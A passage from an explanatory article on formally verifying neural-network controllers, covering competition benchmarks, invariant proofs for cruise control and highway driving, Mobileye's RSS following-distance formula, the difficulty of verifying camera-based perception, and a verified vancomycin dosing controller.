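| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | unknown | no result | unknown |

In CartPole, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. CORA completed the proof only when the starting range of each of the four variables was reduced to 40 per cent of the original. Since 0.4<sup>4</sup> is about 0.026, the proof covers less than 3 per cent of the original starting set by volume. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control steps loosen the bounds.

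In the docking benchmark, one spacecraft approaches another and must obey a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks. The controller obeyed the limit in simulations, but the set of states CORA calculated grew too large to prove that it always would. JuliaReach found a proof only for a range of starting speeds half as wide. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit, because the spacecraft's motion and the controller are both fairly simple.

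The way a neural network is trained can greatly affect how hard it is to verify. In the navigation benchmark, two networks of the same size steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. One learned from individual states, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from rewards. The other was trained to be robust by learning from whole sets of nearby states. CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinary network and 2 seconds on the robust one, and it had to divide the starting set repeatedly for the ordinary network. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 640 boxes for the ordinary network and 25 for the robust one.

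Some verification results depend on assumptions about timing or people. Three tools proved that a controller steadies a pendulum when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, models the same controller as reacting continuously, and under that assumption it fails. In an aircraft benchmark, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can choose from several accelerations. For one starting speed, CORA proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and found a violation if the pilot always picks the worst one.

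All the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The organisers reused the 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the four tools solved essentially the same ones as the year before.

### Proof for an unlimited time

The safety of a cruise-control system must not depend on how long the trip lasts, as Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. A reachable set that grows at every step is of little use for a two-hour drive. The alternative is an invariant, a condition that remains true however long the system runs. The proof has three parts:

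- The condition holds at the start.
- If it holds when the controller makes a decision, it holds until the next decision.
- No state that satisfies it is a collision.

The proof analyses only one decision but covers any number of them by using an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every decision preserves. In the stop-sign proof by Fulton and colleagues, the invariant was that the car can still stop before the sign.

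Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for such proofs. It describes systems that combine a computer's separate decisions with continuous motion. A typical claim has the form

start → [(control; motion)*] safe.

The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the square brackets stand for every possible outcome. The formula means that the system is safe after any number of rounds of control and motion, from any permitted start. The program KeYmaera X checks the proof.

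The "control" part usually describes a control envelope, the set of actions proved safe in each state. A controller may choose any of those actions, for example to save fuel or give a smoother ride. A single proof covers all controllers that stay inside the envelope.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) illustrates this with a deliberately unrealistic car. Its position p must stay above zero, and its controller can set any velocity v instantly but may then have to hold it for up to T seconds. The envelope allows every v for which p + Tv > 0, and the invariant is p > 0. A network that always chooses v = −p/(2T) stays inside the envelope, because p + Tv is then p/2. One that always chooses v = −1 leaves the envelope once p ≤ T.

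VerSAILLE, the method that Teuber and colleagues developed, makes this check for larger networks and more realistic physics. It starts from an envelope that someone has already proved safe. A technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that tests whether a given action is allowed in a given state. A network verifier then searches for a counterexample:

∃x: inv(x) ∧ ¬allowed(x, g(x)).

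Here x is a state, inv is the invariant and g is the network. If no counterexample exists, the network never outputs an action outside the envelope, so the proof for unlimited time also applies to the network. The search excludes states that violate the invariant, because a collision may be unavoidable from them.

This query concerns a single calculation by the network, so the verifier does not have to follow the car's motion step by step. It is still harder than a local robustness query because it covers every state the car may meet, not just the neighbourhood of one input, and because it contains squares, since braking distance depends on the square of speed. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines, pass the resulting queries to an ordinary verifier, and check any counterexample against the exact formula. Their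 approach is sound and complete for ReLU networks. On cruise-control networks, it took between 47 and 300 seconds to finish a proof or list every region with counterexamples.

The main test covered eight networks that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Each had 270 ReLUs, and the check covered encounters with aircraft in level flight. Two networks passed. For the other six, the tool listed between about 5,000 and 49,000 regions of unsafe states. In one example, the pilot was already following advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more when the network advised a descent at the same rate. Six seconds later the two aircraft were dangerously close, within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

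VerSAILLE needs an expert or another program to supply the envelope and the invariant. Some researchers instead train a second network, called a neural barrier function, to act as the invariant. It assigns each state a number, and a verifier checks that no control step can lead from the safe side of a threshold to the unsafe side. Teuber and colleagues report that earlier work of this kind had handled at most 30 neurons in similar settings. Li and colleagues now use α,β-CROWN for such checks.

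Better tools alone may not make more case studies possible. Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle is a shortage of neural controllers that are actually safe for an unlimited time.

### Two highway networks that failed

Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to a car on a simulated highway, a challenge set for the 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods. Their proof rests on these assumptions:

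- Two cars of equal length drive on one straight lane, and neither reverses or exceeds a top speed.
- The other car may brake or accelerate at any moment, within fixed limits.
- The controlled car can always brake at a guaranteed minimum rate, and its controller makes a decision at least once every T seconds.
- The controller knows the exact positions and speeds.
- At the start, the controlled car can still avoid a collision by braking.

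When the controlled car is behind, the envelope allows it to accelerate only if it could begin braking at its next decision and still stop without touching the car ahead, even if that car braked as hard as possible. A proof in KeYmaera X shows that no collision can occur under these rules, however long the cars drive. The proof uses symbols instead of particular numbers, so it holds for any top speed, reaction time or braking rate that fits the assumptions.

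The networks did not do as well as the envelope. The first network had two layers of 256 neurons and chose between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. When Prebet and colleagues presented the work, they reported that it had no crashes in 1,000 ordinary simulations. The verifier then ran for 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions in which the network chose an action outside the envelope. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes, and braking would have prevented all of them. When the car in front made an emergency stop, the number of crashes rose to 3,593.

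Prebet and colleagues trace the failure partly to the simulator, highway-env. Its other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula developed to study congestion, and they rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond to hard braking. In another 1,000 simulations, the front car made an emergency stop and the controlled car could brake only at its guaranteed minimum rate. The network crashed in 996 of them, although braking could have prevented the crash from every starting state. It never crashed when software overrode actions outside the envelope.

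Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network on harder examples. In each control round, other cars had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80 per cent of the starting states satisfied the invariant. They also cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make verification easier. The smaller network had no crashes in 1,000 simulations with a braking front car, but the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with a braking front car.

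These figures show that 1,000 simulations without a crash can miss thousands of unsafe situations. They do not give the chance of a crash on an ordinary drive, because the simulations that ended in crashes began in states where the verifier had already found a fault. They also do not show that the second network was worse, because its check covered up to five cars instead of two.

A few of the crashes seemed to contradict the proof because the controlled car crashed even when it made an emergency stop. This happened in 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking front car. The model in the proof treats motion as continuous, but the simulator moves cars forward in small time steps. With smaller steps, these crashes disappeared, while almost all the crashes that the network had caused remained. Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with one run at 10 steps per second and another at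 100.

The networks supplied with the challenge had a more basic mismatch with the written specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's default setting it lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. The proof therefore did not apply to those networks, so Prebet and colleagues trained their own with direct control of acceleration. They treated the specification as correct and the simulator as wrong, but note that such a specification may not always exist.

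Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, found similar faults with a different method. They calculated the largest set of states in which a car can remain safe under stated limits, then checked whether the controllers' C++ code could take the car out of that set within one step. Only one of four cruise controllers passed, a model-predictive controller that plans several steps ahead and includes the safety limits in its calculations. A neural controller with 151 parameters failed, as did a version of the Intelligent Driver Model. In each counterexample, the car braked too little while the vehicle ahead slowed down. The controllers failed even though the check assumed perfect perception and a lead vehicle that never brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared.

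### The safe following distance in RSS

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules from Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as a minimum standard that every self-driving car should meet. Its formula for following distance comes from a worst case in three stages:

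1. The lead car, travelling at speed w, brakes at its maximum rate B. It stops after w²/2B.
2. The following car, travelling at speed v, takes a time ρ to react. In the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time, so it covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
3. The following car then brakes at a rate of at least b. It stops after a further (v + aρ)²/2b.

The cars do not touch if the following car's total distance is no greater than the initial gap plus the lead car's stopping distance. The smallest safe gap is therefore

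d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B.

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Prebet and colleagues use the same condition in their envelope, with different symbols. It also matches the stop-sign rule of Fulton and colleagues if the sign is replaced by the point where the lead car stops.

Suppose that both cars travel at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour. The reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration 2 metres per second squared, the following car's braking 4 and the lead car's braking 8. The following car covers 15.25 metres while it reacts and about 120.1 metres while it brakes, and the lead car needs 56.25 metres to stop. The safe gap is about 79 metres. Changing the assumptions changes the result considerably:

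| Assumptions | Safe gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| As above | 79 m |
| Reaction time of 0.8 s | 93 m |
| Own braking of 3 m/s² | 119 m |
| Own braking of 8 m/s² | 19 m |
| Both cars' braking halved, as on a slippery road | 143 m |

Suppose the car keeps a gap of 79 metres because its software assumes it can brake at 4 metres per second squared, but worn tyres or a wet patch reduce this to 3. In the worst case, it hits the stationary lead car at 15.5 metres per second, or 56 kilometres per hour. As in the stop-sign example, the formula is correct but one of its parameters is wrong.

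RSS defines a safe sideways distance similarly. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too short, so the automated car does not have to brake for a car that is just ahead but well to one side.

### Objections to RSS and its authors' replies

Critics object most often to the choice of parameters. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews work arguing that braking power and road friction vary so much that values fixed in advance are either unsafe or too cautious. Values that match average human driving may allow too much risk in bad weather and slow the car needlessly in good weather. *SafeCast* (2025) lists road surface, weather, vehicle mass and driving style among the causes of variation.

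Large gaps are hard to keep in dense traffic. Nenchev and colleagues cite a German rule of thumb that recommends a gap in metres of about half the speed in kilometres per hour, which gives 54 metres in the example above. A car that leaves 79 metres gives others room to move in, and has to drop back again when they do. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative, and considers this desirable for guarantees about cars on the road. It compares them with a physical limit at which cars react instantly and brake as hard as they can. At that limit, two cars with equal speeds and equal brakes need no gap. The 79 metres therefore consist entirely of allowances for a delayed reaction and for weaker braking by the car behind.

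One remedy is to adjust the parameters during the drive. *SafeCast*, which predicts the movements of other vehicles, infers limits on acceleration and braking from their recent paths. *VLM-CASE* uses a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text, to adapt the safety limits to the surroundings. Both could avoid large gaps on a dry road. But the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the estimate. An estimate of 4 metres per second squared on a road that allows only 3 leads to the same collision as a fixed value of 4.

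The developers reply that drivers already rely on such assumptions without stating them. Intel (2019), which owned Mobileye, argued that the human duty to drive cautiously does not specifically define what is safe and is almost impossible to enforce. An automated car needs explicit numbers in any case, and RSS puts them in a form that others can examine. Shashua (2017) said in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* that he and his co-authors wanted the proposal to start a discussion among companies, car makers and regulators. These are good reasons to publish the parameters, but they do not settle what the parameters should be or who is responsible when a road does not match them.

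Another objection is that a car can obey every rule and still be in a crash that someone else causes. EE Times, an electronics trade publication, reported that academics had initially responded very positively to RSS, but also questioned whether assigning fault is the same as ensuring safety. "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars", the paper that introduced RSS, argues that no car can promise to avoid every collision, since one that is boxed in by traffic may be unable to escape a driver who swerves into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the automated car does not cause a crash. It also requires the car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing, if it can do so without causing another.

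RSS also does little to verify that the car has measured its surroundings correctly. Researchers have extended it to some situations with limited visibility, as *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) notes, but the distance formula still needs the position and speed of the car ahead. In a conference keynote, *The Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) Formal Model toward Safety Guarantees*, Shashua said that a formal model can separate planning errors from the errors that developers must look for by collecting driving data. Perception errors are in the second group. If the perception software overlooks a stationary lorry, the planner has no distance to compare with the safe one, and the car drives on at full speed.

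## Why camera-based driving resists proof

The proofs for cruise control and following distance start from known positions and speeds. In a car that relies on cameras, a neural network estimates those values from images or turns the images directly into steering. Extending a proof back to the camera requires defining the set of images the network may receive and the correct output for each one, which nobody has done for ordinary road scenes.

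### Defining a pedestrian in pixels

"The network detects every pedestrian" looks like a natural query for a verifier:

*For every image x, if x contains a pedestrian, then f(x) reports one.*

A verifier can analyse what a network computes from an image, but to prove that the network detects pedestrians, it also needs "this image contains a pedestrian" written as a formula over pixel values, and no such formula exists. A pedestrian may be near or far, half hidden behind a van, or pushing a bicycle in the rain. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS* that any handmade description would be incomplete.

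Defining a pedestrian precisely by body parts does not help, because someone then has to define each part in pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers such a definition, a logical formula that requires legs, arms, a torso and a head.

Engineers can specify how a detector's output should behave over time. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives the example that each newly detected object must receive a class, such as "pedestrian", within one second and keep it until the object disappears. The example was motivated by the 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but its software kept changing the pedestrian's class and so could not predict the pedestrian's path. Engineers can check such a rule on recorded drives, but a detector can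 satisfy it while labeling a pedestrian as a signpost throughout, or while never detecting the pedestrian.

### Why small pixel changes are a poor substitute

Local robustness does not need the definition because it starts from a single image, but no size of neighbourhood suits driving. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a patch of road has a brightness of 0.6 by day and 0.1 at night. A box around the daytime image must let each pixel change by at least 0.5 to include the night-time image. Because the pixels can change independently, the box also contains television static and roads with the lane markings erased or moved. Around a uniformly grey image of brightness 0.5, such a box contains every possible image.

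No useful steering network gives the same answer for all of these images, so the property is false and even a perfect verifier could not prove it. Ghalan and colleagues object to pixel boxes because a box large enough to include night images also contains images that no camera can form.

Verification can be difficult even when the allowed changes to an image are small. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a network with about 234,000 parameters to find the centre of a track built from LEGO plates. Several verifiers could not process the network. NNV could, and it calculated that changing each normalised brightness value by up to 0.001 might put the predicted centre anywhere from pixel 9 to pixel 107 of an image 112 pixels wide. With changes of up to 0.01, the range covered the whole image. Such bounds can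 be loose, so the network's output may vary less than this, but these bounds cannot be used to prove that the car stays on the track.

### A proof about fog, night and low sun

Ghalan and colleagues replaced the box with a set that has one free number per camera position. They rendered the same view twice in the CARLA simulator, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended the two images:

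x(s) = x<sub>clear</sub> + s(x<sub>cond</sub> − x<sub>clear</sub>), with s between 0 and 1.

The variable s measures the strength of the condition, from 0 (a clear image) to 1 (full strength). The verifier splits this range into 16 intervals and uses CROWN to bound the steering in each.

The study covered a highway and an urban arterial road. For each road, one network was trained only in clear conditions and a wider one was trained in all four conditions. The networks had to be small enough to verify, so they learned by imitating a larger network. They had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, although the largest was nearly as big as the network it imitated, which had about 107,000.

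The lane was 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which left 0.668 metres on each side. To compare the network's output with that distance, Ghalan and colleagues converted it into a steering limit. At speed v, a steering error Δδ turns a car with wheelbase L away from its lane at a rate of about vΔδ/L. If the error lasts for T seconds, the car drifts sideways by

y = v²T²Δδ/2L.

At a speed of 8.94 metres per second, with a wheelbase of 3.005 metres and T of 1.85 seconds, a drift of 0.668 metres corresponds to a steering error of 0.84 degrees. A network passes if its average error over the lap stays within this limit for every combination of strengths along the road. The error is the difference between the network's steering and its steering in clear conditions, so the clear cases pass automatically. The table shows the other 12 cases and gives the largest drift for each one in which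 the car stayed in its lane.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane (0.40 m); passed | Left lane; not passed | Left lane; not passed |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane (0.11 m); passed | Stayed in lane (0.26 m); passed | Stayed in lane (0.16 m); passed |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane; not passed | Left lane; not passed | Left lane; not passed |
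| Arterial, all conditions | Stayed in lane (0.59 m); not passed | Stayed in lane (0.30 m); not passed | Stayed in lane (0.67 m); passed |

The calculation agreed with the drives in 10 of the 12 cases, and every network that passed the calculation stayed in its lane. Both disagreements involve the arterial network trained in all conditions, for which the calculation found patterns of varying strength along the road that raise the error to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. The test drives applied one strength to the whole road, so they could not include these patterns.

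The verdicts do not reliably show how much room the car has left. The same network passed in low sun, where it used all 0.668 metres, but did not pass at night, where it used less than half of that.

The arterial network trained only in clear conditions performed worst between the tested conditions in low sun, as it did in fog. Its calculated error was 0.37 times the limit with low sun at full strength but 1.87 times the limit at 60 per cent strength. On the highway, full strength was always the worst single strength, so ordinary test drives would have found every failure that a single strength could cause.

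However, the car also left its lane in full-strength low sun, as it had in fog, even though the calculation had found no problem there. This may be partly because the calculation averages the error over 133 points along a lap, which takes about four minutes. An error of five times the limit at two neighbouring points could carry the car out of its lane but would add less than 0.1 to the average. Ghalan and colleagues had first tested only the worst frame, but that test rejected networks that drove well.

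The results also depend on T, which Ghalan and colleagues fitted to the errors at which cars began to leave the lane on the highway. The agreement on that road is therefore partly a result of the fitting. They found that the highway verdicts stay the same over a wide range of T, but some arterial results are more sensitive to it. The calculated error, as a multiple of the limit, grows with T². If T were 1.5 seconds, roughly a surprised driver's reaction time, the error for the worst single strength of fog would be 0.66 times the limit instead of 1.01. The two patterns that counted against the network trained in all conditions would also fall within the limit.

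All the evidence comes from a simulator, with one camera and a fixed speed of 32 kilometres per hour. At 108 kilometres per hour, the same formula would allow a steering error of only about 0.07 degrees. The blended images are also not quite realistic, because thin fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A blend with 41 per cent fog keeps at least 59 per cent of the contrast at any distance.

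Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard formula for fog. Its images matched those from the CARLA simulator fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's. They also abandoned rain, because CARLA draws it with random changes that a blend of two images cannot represent. Paired photographs from real roads did not work because the clear and degraded views came from separate drives, so the camera position and the scene had changed too.

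### Changes that a driver would recognise

Ghalan and colleagues' blend is a semantic perturbation, a change that has a meaning in the scene and depends on only a few numbers. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) applies the idea to objects that move or change shape within set limits. It calculates a range of values for each pixel, then passes these ranges through the controller and the equations of motion to find the reachable set.

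Such proofs assume that the chosen changes match the ones the car will meet, so a proof about fog and camera angle does not cover a dirty lens. They also require knowing how the camera image depends on the car's position, which is easy in a simulator and difficult on a road.

Another problem is time, because important properties of perception concern sequences of images, as Fulton and colleagues note. One example is object permanence, the fact that a child who runs behind a parked van still exists. Verifiers for image networks handle many pixels but treat each image separately, while tools for moving vehicles handle time but were not designed for images.

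### Replacing the sensor with a model

Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose including the simulator in the proof. If g is the simulator and s a list of its settings, the query becomes

for all s in S: Φ(s, f(g(s))).

The simulator's settings specify where each pedestrian stands, so the property Φ can compare the network's answer with the correct one. "Detects every pedestrian" then becomes a precise claim, but only about pedestrians as the simulator draws them. Girard-Satabin and colleagues verified a toy example, while a realistic simulator could have thousands or millions of settings.

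Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, tested how well a proof about a modelled sensor applies to a real one. They trained small neural networks to steer a model racing car around a corridor using lidar. They described the walls with geometry, so they could calculate the distance each laser ray should measure. They then tried to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. The lidar had 1,081 rays, but the verifier could handle only about 40, because each extra ray could hit different walls, which multiplied the number of cases to check.

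Twelve networks that used 21 lidar rays then drove the real car ten times each, and ten of the twelve had passed verification. In a corridor with most reflective surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe, but only 72 were safe with the surfaces uncovered. Shiny surfaces deflected some rays, so the lidar showed open space where there was a wall. One verified network crashed in all ten runs in the uncovered corridor, while one that the tool had failed to verify was safe in eight. The proofs assumed that every ray returned the correct distance, which was false in the uncovered corridor.

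*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that tries to include such faults. It starts with perfect sensor readings and adds errors learned from real data, including reflected lidar rays. Its guarantee depends on how well the learned errors match the real ones. The paper also describes a method that guarantees 75 per cent safety for a simulated racing car with noisy lidar, which is far below what a road car would need.

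A neural network can generate the camera images used in verification. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. Its image generator, called a world model, produces a 32 by 32 pixel image from the car's distance to the obstacle, its speed and a few numbers for conditions such as lighting. The verifier analyses the generator, the perception network, the controller and the car's motion together, so it has to consider only a few variables instead of every pixel.

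They divided the starting distances and speeds, up to 60 metres and 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. An earlier method, used with an older generator of greyscale images, had left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. The new method decided every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in 3,464. Most of these failures were probably unavoidable. At full braking, the simulated car slows at about 7.9 metres per second squared, so no controller could stop it in time from just under a third of the starting states.

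With the new generator and colour images, the researchers have proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. Another 1,825 remain undecided, nearly all because the tool has not analysed them yet. The analysis has taken 550 hours on a graphics processor.

The guarantee applies to the generated images, and nothing proves that a real camera would produce only images like them. Akinwande and colleagues also trained the generator on simulated frames. More accurate perception also made the proof harder. One perception network had 1.73 million parameters and used attention, the central operation in transformers. Its distance error was less than half that of a smaller convolutional network, but in about ten hours, the verifier proved only 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 for the smaller network.

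### Bounding the error of an estimate

A perception contract specifies how far the network's estimate may be from the truth in each situation, which avoids modelling images altogether. For example, if the contract limits the error in the estimated distance to the car ahead to 5 metres, a controller that needs a true gap of 79 metres can keep an estimated gap of at least 84.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract M that gives a set of permitted estimates for every true state. It must meet two conditions:

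- **Conformance:** in every state and environment that the contract covers, the network's estimate is in the permitted set.
- **Correctness:** the car stays safe whichever permitted estimate its controller receives.

The second condition is an ordinary problem about a controller and a vehicle, so existing methods can prove it. The first condition depends on how images relate to the real world. Mitra and colleagues explain that neural network verifiers cannot prove this condition, because it compares the network's estimate with a true state that is not part of the image. Researchers check it with data instead.

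A contract can also help engineers define where a car may drive. They can start with a wide range of conditions and narrow it until both requirements hold. Mitra and colleagues report using this method to find ranges of ambient light and sun angle suitable for automated aircraft landings. The result is only as reliable as the data behind the first requirement.

Miao and colleagues used a contract to correct perception while a simulated car followed another. Their software works backwards from the network's estimate to the true states that could have produced it, then acts as if the car were in the riskiest one. They tested 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. Without the correction, the car crashed or left its lane in 45, all in bad weather. The correction prevented this in 33 of the 45 and lengthened the drives by an average of only 2.8 per cent. In the other 12, the true state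 was sometimes outside the set the software calculated.

In separate tests, the calculated set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. The safety theorem assumes that it always does, so the theorem did not apply to about one estimate in eleven. The correction is still useful, but the proof cannot show how often it will work on a real road.

The simplest remedy is to start the proof after perception, as the cruise-control proofs do. These proofs assume that perception is accurate but give no way to check this. A contract at least expresses the assumption as a number that can be tested against road data and found wrong.

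### Larger models and written reasoning

Current driving models are far larger than the networks in these studies. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model with 34 billion parameters, takes images from up to seven cameras and produces a path and a written explanation for it. It has about 20,000 times as many parameters as the largest perception network that Akinwande and colleagues tested. Parameter count is an imperfect guide to how hard a model is to verify, but large language-based models also rely on attention, which current verifiers handle poorly. No existing method comes close to proving a safety property of such a model as a whole.

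Written explanations do not reliably make up for this, because they need not match the reason for an action. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can give persuasive explanations and still choose poor paths. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on an earlier Alpamayo model in which small image changes altered the car's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while the explanation stayed the same.

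Jain and colleagues tested a more limited use of language. A vision-language model listed facts about the scene, such as a red light or the distance to the car ahead. Fixed rules then removed any path that conflicted with a listed fact, such as one that crossed the stop line at a red light. A person could therefore check the reason for every intervention.

The rules raised the score on a difficult driving benchmark from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. A control that changed the same paths without using the facts scored 2.0 points lower, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference included zero, so the listed facts may not have caused the improvement. When Jain and colleagues supplied exact facts from maps and annotations, the score rose to 45.6, with a clear margin over the control.

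The listed facts were often wrong. The simulator confirmed the stated reason in only 40 per cent of interventions. Before a final round of training, the model found 89 per cent of red lights in simulated images but only 65 per cent in real ones.

Large models make it even harder to prove properties of the whole system, but they do not rule out proofs about its parts. The survey notes that developers can train a system end to end and still keep explicit intermediate outputs, such as a map of occupied space or a list of candidate paths. A verifier could then prove that the car never chooses a path through space marked as occupied. That proof would still hold if the network marked the space around a pedestrian as free, and the car might then hit the pedestrian.

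## What can be proved about medical networks

The strongest proof about a medical network concerns treatment control, not diagnosis. A dosing controller turns a few measurements into one number, the dose, and pharmacologists have formulas for how a dose changes the drug's concentration in the blood. Engineers can therefore write "never toxic" as an inequality on that concentration. Diagnosis has no such formula, so proofs about diagnostic networks cover weaker properties.

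### How the dosing proof works

Vancomycert, the vancomycin controller built by Sirman and colleagues, addresses a common harm. They cite a finding that the drug damaged the kidneys of 31.7 per cent of patients in clinical practice. Their model gives the concentration t hours after a dose D as

C(D, t) = aD/(V(a − k)) × (e<sup>−kt</sup> − e<sup>−at</sup>).

V is the volume in which the drug spreads, a is the rate at which the body absorbs it, and k is the rate at which the body clears it. The concentration peaks after p = ln(a/k)/(a − k) hours. At the peak, the formula reduces to hD, where h = e<sup>−kp</sup>/V is the concentration each milligram adds.

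Let c be the concentration when the network f chooses a dose, and L the toxic limit. The network must satisfy

c + h·f(c) ≤ L, for every c from 0 to L.

Suppose a is 1 per hour, k is 0.1 per hour, V is 50 litres and L is 40 milligrams per litre. The peak comes after 2.6 hours, and a dose of 1,000 milligrams adds 15.5 milligrams per litre. A patient at 25 milligrams per litre is 15 below the limit, so the network may give at most 968 milligrams.

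The inequality makes "the concentration is at most L" an invariant, like the braking conditions in the driving proofs. When the next dose is due, the earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their remaining concentration can only fall. The new dose adds at most the difference between L and that remaining concentration. The same reasoning applies to every later dose, so the limit holds however long the treatment lasts, provided that doses are at least p apart. In Vancomycert, they are 12 hours apart.

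Two programs check the two halves of this argument. Marabou, a neural network verifier, checks that the inequality holds for every permitted combination of the network's five inputs. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons. Rocq, a proof assistant, checks each step of the written proof that the inequality keeps the patient below the limit.

A specification language called Vehicle translates one written property for both Marabou and Rocq. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that earlier work of this kind, including VerSAILLE, joined the two halves of the proof by hand, with no program to check that they matched. However, Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom without rechecking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof.

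### What the dosing proof assumes about the patient

The Rocq proof holds for any values of a, k and V, but Marabou needs specific numbers, so someone has to rerun the check for a patient with different values. The check also keeps V fixed while weight ranges from 50 to 100 kilograms, although heavier patients usually have a larger V. Letting V depend on weight would make the property non-linear, and Vehicle accepts only linear properties.

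The clearance rate k matters most, because it falls when the kidneys fail. In the example above, 1,200 milligrams every 12 hours would eventually produce peaks of about 28 milligrams per litre. If the patient's kidneys clear the drug at half the assumed rate, the same doses produce peaks of about 47, above the limit of 40. The theorem does not rule this out, because it uses the model's concentration as the network's input. A blood test before each dose would reveal most of the error, since the level would be about 31 instead of the expected 11.

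The theorem also leaves out some of the drug in patients who have already received vancomycin. The starting concentration is an input to the network for the first dose, but after that the formula includes only the doses the network has given. Suppose the patient starts at 30 milligrams per litre and the first dose uses up the 10 still allowed. Twelve hours later the true concentration is about 13, but the formula includes only 4 of that. A network that satisfies the inequality could then give a dose that raises the concentration to about 46. Including the starting drug in the formula, or measuring the concentration before each dose, would fix this.

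Sirman and colleagues trained the network entirely on simulated data, covering 50 patients for 24 days each, to imitate a hand-written rule for choosing doses. They did not evaluate how well the network treats infections, because they wanted only to show that a network could meet the safety property.

A simpler design could give the same guarantee by having software cap any proposed dose at (L − c)/h. The Rocq proof would then apply regardless of what proposed the dose, so the network would not need to be verified. Verifying the network does show that it stays within the limit without the cap, which matters if frequent capping would make the treatment worse.

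### Robustness proofs for diagnostic networks

For networks that read signals or scans, researchers have mostly proved local robustness. Some of the smallest monitor a single patient. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, trained 23 networks to detect epileptic seizures from brain signals and 14 to detect irregular heartbeats, each for one person. They then set as many weights as possible to zero without changing each network's answers on a validation set. With fewer nonzero weights, the verifiers could compute tighter bounds and prove robustness in more cases.

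The gain was up to 24-fold for seizures and up to 34-fold for heartbeats. Such ratios can start from a very low base. In the same study, one network for handwritten digits improved 76-fold, from 0.5 to 38 per cent of images. With the change, average accuracy fell from 85.7 to 82.5 per cent for the seizure networks and rose from 91.5 to 92.0 per cent for the heartbeat networks.

Segmentation networks, which label every pixel as, for example, "lung" or "not lung", are much larger, and Tumlin and colleagues analyse them by sampling. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, describe a recent version of the method:

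1. Make 4,000 randomly altered copies of a scan, run the network on them, and enclose the outputs in a convex shape.
2. Make another 8,000 copies and measure how far each output lies from that shape.
3. Enlarge the shape to allow for the second-largest error.
4. Count a pixel as robust if its label stays the same throughout the enlarged shape.

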